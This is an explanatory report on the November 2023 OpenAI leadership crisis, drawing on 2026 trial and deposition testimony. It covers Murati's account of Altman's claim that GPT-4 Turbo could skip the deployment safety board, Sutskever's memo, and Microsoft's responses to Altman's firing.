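OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023. Some time earlier, Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the deployment safety board. Murati asked Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, who gave her a different answer. In a video deposition shown to the jury on 6 May 2026, a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she replied "No", Peters reports. She described a "misalignment" between the two men's accounts and said that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

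Peters does not say which model this was, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. In one of the memos about Altman that Sutskever sent to other directors in the autumn of 2023, Altman tells Murati that GPT-4 Turbo needs no safety approval and cites Kwon. When Murati asks Kwon about this on Slack, he replies that he is "confused where sam got that impression". The people and the claim are the same as in Murati's testimony.

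Sutskever's memo agrees with Murati's testimony, but the two are not independent, since she supplied him with material for his memos. She also has a motive to damage Altman, because she now runs a competitor to OpenAI. Kwon's message is better corroboration of her account on this point, because he wrote it at the time, when no lawsuit was expected, and he still works for Altman.

Altman's intent is harder to judge. If a review was required only for models above a certain capability, someone could honestly argue that a cheaper version of a model already reviewed did not need another one. Altman may have heard a lawyer say something like that and treated it as a decision. OpenAI has not offered this explanation, and a representative said only that the matter was "not a big deal". That is right in the sense that the model was reviewed, but the review happened because Murati checked what Altman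 had told her.

Press reports disagree with Microsoft about whose board this was. Peters describes it as OpenAI's deployment safety board, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, calls it internal. It was probably the joint board. Microsoft used this name for the joint board in October 2023, within weeks of GPT-4 Turbo's release, and no source describes a second body with the same name at OpenAI. A reporter could easily mistake a board that reviewed OpenAI's models for OpenAI's own. Still, Murati's quoted testimony doesn't mention Microsoft, and a full transcript might settle the question.

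If the exemption was from the joint board's review, Microsoft would also have lost its chance to review the model. Altman pushed to skip a step in this case, and there is no evidence that Microsoft asked him to or knew about it.

### Does the board still exist?

Neither company seems to have announced the end of the Deployment Safety Board, but there is no recent evidence that it still operates. In October 2023 Microsoft expected the process "to evolve over time". OpenAI then built up its own reviews. According to ThePrint, OpenAI said late that year that an advisory group would study safety reports and pass them to its executives and directors. The executives would decide whether to release a model, and the directors could reverse their decisions. In the spring of 2024 OpenAI added a safety and security committee.

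These arrangements establish who makes the final decision, which Microsoft left open when it described the joint board. They give Microsoft no part in that decision. They also don't obviously cover what happened in India, where it was Microsoft that gave users access to the model.

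## What passed between Murati and Microsoft in November 2023?

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, they made Murati interim chief executive, and Microsoft publicly backed her. Over the next two days, Nadella relied on her to find out why the board had acted. She already knew a good deal about its reasons because she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Nothing public shows that she told Microsoft this, and Nadella's later testimony suggests she didn't.

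### The screenshots

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified on 1 October 2025 that he was waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. In the autumn of 2023 he talked to three of them: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether Sutskever had screenshots. Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo, and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

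The material Sutskever got from Murati included the messages about GPT-4 Turbo, texts between Altman and Brockman, and her own written review of Altman. Sutskever also relied on her for accounts of events that neither of them had seen. He wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the startup programme Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for creating chaos. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," Sutskever testified. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

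Some of the memo was therefore third-hand by the time the directors read it. The GPT-4 Turbo material was much better evidence because it included Kwon's own message. In deposition testimony that Heath reproduces, McCauley agreed that six incidents, including the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, had led the board to act. She said the directors had seen screenshots of that dispute. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

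Sutskever testified that he thought firing Altman was appropriate, but there is no record of Murati asking for it. She said in 2026 that the board had asked for feedback and that everything she had told it about what she was seeing was accurate. Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo, though he did not definitely remember doing so. If he did, she almost certainly realized that it was leading to Altman's dismissal.

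### Thursday evening and Friday

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. They told her that evening, and she promised to keep quiet. They took her agreement to mean that she supported the decision, or at least wouldn't fight it.

The directors kept the plan from Nadella because they thought he might warn Altman. Shortly before noon in California on Friday, Murati called Nadella and Scott. According to GeekWire, the call came 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, too late for Microsoft to do much about it. It isn't clear whether the directors asked her to call or she decided to herself. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that she had sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". She had known about the decision since the night before, so she was probably reacting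 to what she now had to do as much as to the news.

Nadella then phoned D'Angelo, who said Altman had committed no impropriety but otherwise repeated the board's public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

The same day, Murati sent staff a memo urging them to stay focused. She wrote that she had spoken to Scott and Nadella, "who expressed their unwavering support". She did not mention Altman by name, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) said Microsoft remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team". Most of the statement was about Microsoft's products and its "full access to everything we need" from OpenAI. Nadella was mainly reassuring customers, so the statement is weak evidence of Murati's abilities as a chief executive.

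It did little to calm OpenAI's staff. The board had also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company that night. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too.

### Microsoft's three plans

On a video call soon after the news, Nadella, Scott and other Microsoft executives discussed three possible responses:

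- Plan A was to support Murati and work with her to get the board to reverse its decision, or at least explain it.
- Plan B was to use Microsoft's leverage to bring Altman back and replace some of the directors. This leverage included billions of dollars that Microsoft had promised OpenAI but not yet paid.
- Plan C was to hire Altman and his most talented colleagues and rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, which would then own whatever they invented.

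Plan A depended on the directors giving Murati an explanation she could use, and on the staff accepting her as their leader. The directors believed that confidentiality prevented them from giving examples, and they barely answered employees' questions. On Saturday Lightcap told the company that the board had not acted over malfeasance, or over OpenAI's finances, safety or security. He called the firing "a breakdown in communication", which gave staff even less reason to accept the firing. Murati did not defend the board's decision either. She knew at least some of the directors' reasons, but she and other executives voiced their discontent inside the company.

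Microsoft began preparing its other plans before Plan A had failed. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the pledge to "Mira and the team", Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, and Altman replied "kk". Smith wrote that Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and could file them as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday.

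The day before the board replaced Murati as interim CEO, Microsoft was preparing to hire Altman while still publicly supporting her. A fallback was sensible for a company with $13 billion at stake, but it also meant that Altman could negotiate with the directors knowing that Microsoft would take him and probably most of his staff.

Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion. This would cover matching employees' pay and their unvested OpenAI shares. Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella a figure of $25 billion, or $29 billion if Microsoft also paid for the shares Sutskever owned outright. At the trial, Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026).

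Microsoft's financial offer made a threat to resign much more credible, because leaving without one would have been expensive for the staff. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Thrive, the lead investor, put the deal on hold after the firing.

### Murati's texts on Sunday

By Sunday 19 November, Murati was openly working to reverse the board's decision. With Microsoft's support, she and other executives pressed the directors to resign. She had apparently rehired Altman, since he asked her by text whether D'Angelo knew about the rehiring and she said yes.

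The directors were looking for someone else to run OpenAI. Sutskever testified that they briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Under that plan, he said, Anthropic's leaders would have run the merged company. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the discussions ended. The board then chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and asked Murati to come alone to a meeting, where they told her of the choice.

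She told Altman the news in one of the 78 texts they exchanged over 14 hours. He had asked whether things looked good or bad, explaining, "satya and others anxious". "Directionally very bad," she replied. She called Shear, the new chief executive, a "rando twitch guy" and said she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". Field places part of the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning, but it was probably still Sunday in California, because Nadella mentioned Shear in a statement dated Sunday 19 November.

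Murati also texted Nadella directly. According to Field, she wrote most of the messages they exchanged between 17 and 20 November. In one she told him she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently referring to the board's statement that Sunday defending its decision. The imbalance may not mean much, because the two were in frequent contact in other ways, although Nadella did text Altman about a new company.

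Nadella did not undo Shear's appointment. That night he announced that Microsoft looked forward to working with Shear, and that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. Altman never took the job. He testified that it had tempted him and that he could have "had a much easier life at Microsoft", but that he cared about OpenAI's mission and people, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

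### The letter and the last messages

More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Murati was the first to sign. The signatories complained, among other things, that the directors had replaced her "against the best interests of the company". Scott announced that Microsoft would match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined.

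Early on Monday 20 November, Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". "For real this time?" he asked. She thought so, because Sutskever had signed "our petition". Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he believed OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

Later that morning she asked Nadella to "please make a public statement soon" to show support for OpenAI's team and bring it together. She told him it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had started his own AI company that year.

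Murati had just threatened to leave for Microsoft herself, but the threat was meant to force the directors out, and it would work only if the researchers stayed together long enough. A public statement from Nadella might stop some of them from taking other offers in the meantime. Nadella had the same worry, and said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to "go to our competition".

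### Did Microsoft know about her complaints?

No source shows that Murati told anyone at Microsoft, before or during the crisis, about her complaints or the material she had given Sutskever. The limited evidence suggests that she did not.

At 7:31 on Sunday morning, Scott emailed Nadella, Smith, Hood and Frank Shaw his best understanding of what had happened. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the email. Scott believed Sutskever had been clashing more and more with Altman over several matters. Scott was probably Murati's closest contact at Microsoft, and two days after her call he attributed the firing to a quarrel between Sutskever and Altman.

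Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the board's public statement. He suspected jealousy. According to GeekWire, when Musk's lawyer asked him at the trial why none of the people he had suggested for a new board had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. But three of the six incidents McCauley confirmed were about safety reviews. One of the three was the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, which Murati had documented and which probably concerned the companies' joint review board.

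Nadella probably did not know about that dispute. If Murati had told him, his answer would be hard to explain, although he might have thought the dispute minor, and as the chief executive of a defendant he had reasons not to dwell on safety. Murati could have told him, because by the time she texted Altman about Shear, the directors had, in her words, "walked me through all the reasons". Nadella had been asking for those reasons since Friday.

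### Toner's criticism and Murati's defence

Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the board fired Altman. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that she had a large part in legitimising it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati also seemed to Toner uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the firing.

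Murati said in her video deposition that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after Altman's firing, and that the board had not followed a process people could trust or been transparent about it. She wanted him back, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

Her position is consistent, because someone can report a manager's dishonesty, want it dealt with, and still think a sudden, unexplained dismissal will wreck the company. Her fear was reasonable, since senior researchers had resigned on Friday night, before Microsoft had offered to hire anyone.

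But Toner has a good point about the silence. Staff and Microsoft were acting as if the directors had no serious reasons, and Murati knew they had some. If she had said so on Friday afternoon, Plan A would have had a better chance. The directors could have said so too. They were depending on Murati, but they gave her less than a day's notice and then left her to face the company without an explanation. Toner lost her seat over the affair, so she has a motive to put some of the blame on Murati.

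Murati may also have had a personal reason for caution. According to someone with knowledge of the conversation, Altman told her during those days that people on his side were "going all out" to find damaging information about her. Altman does not recall saying this.

Murati and Toner may also have disagreed about how bad a collapse would be. Sutskever described a meeting where OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting it happen would be consistent with the mission. Murati's main argument for bringing Altman back would not have persuaded someone who believed that.

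Microsoft's offer to employ everyone swayed Toner, at least in part. She testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the mission, according to California Insider. If the staff left, the technology would still be built, but at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no control over it. By Monday, the danger to OpenAI that Murati described came partly from Microsoft's offer and the letter with her name at the top.

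### What Nadella said in court, and what happened to Murati

OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November. Nadella told the jury on 11 May 2026 that a director should have contacted him before the firing, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city". He had feared that employees would leave en masse, and wanted to "hang on to the band", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

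He also denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. This is hard to reconcile with Plan B, unless he was distinguishing between demanding Altman's return and pressing for it. An offer worth up to $29 billion to OpenAI's staff put a lot of pressure on the directors even without a demand.

On 21 November Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting board seat.

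In his statement that night, Nadella said Altman and Brockman, "along with the OAI leadership team", had a key role in OpenAI's future. He did not name Murati, who went back to being chief technology officer. She testified that her problems with Altman continued after his return. She said he put off or avoided controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. She resigned on 25 September 2024 and now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.
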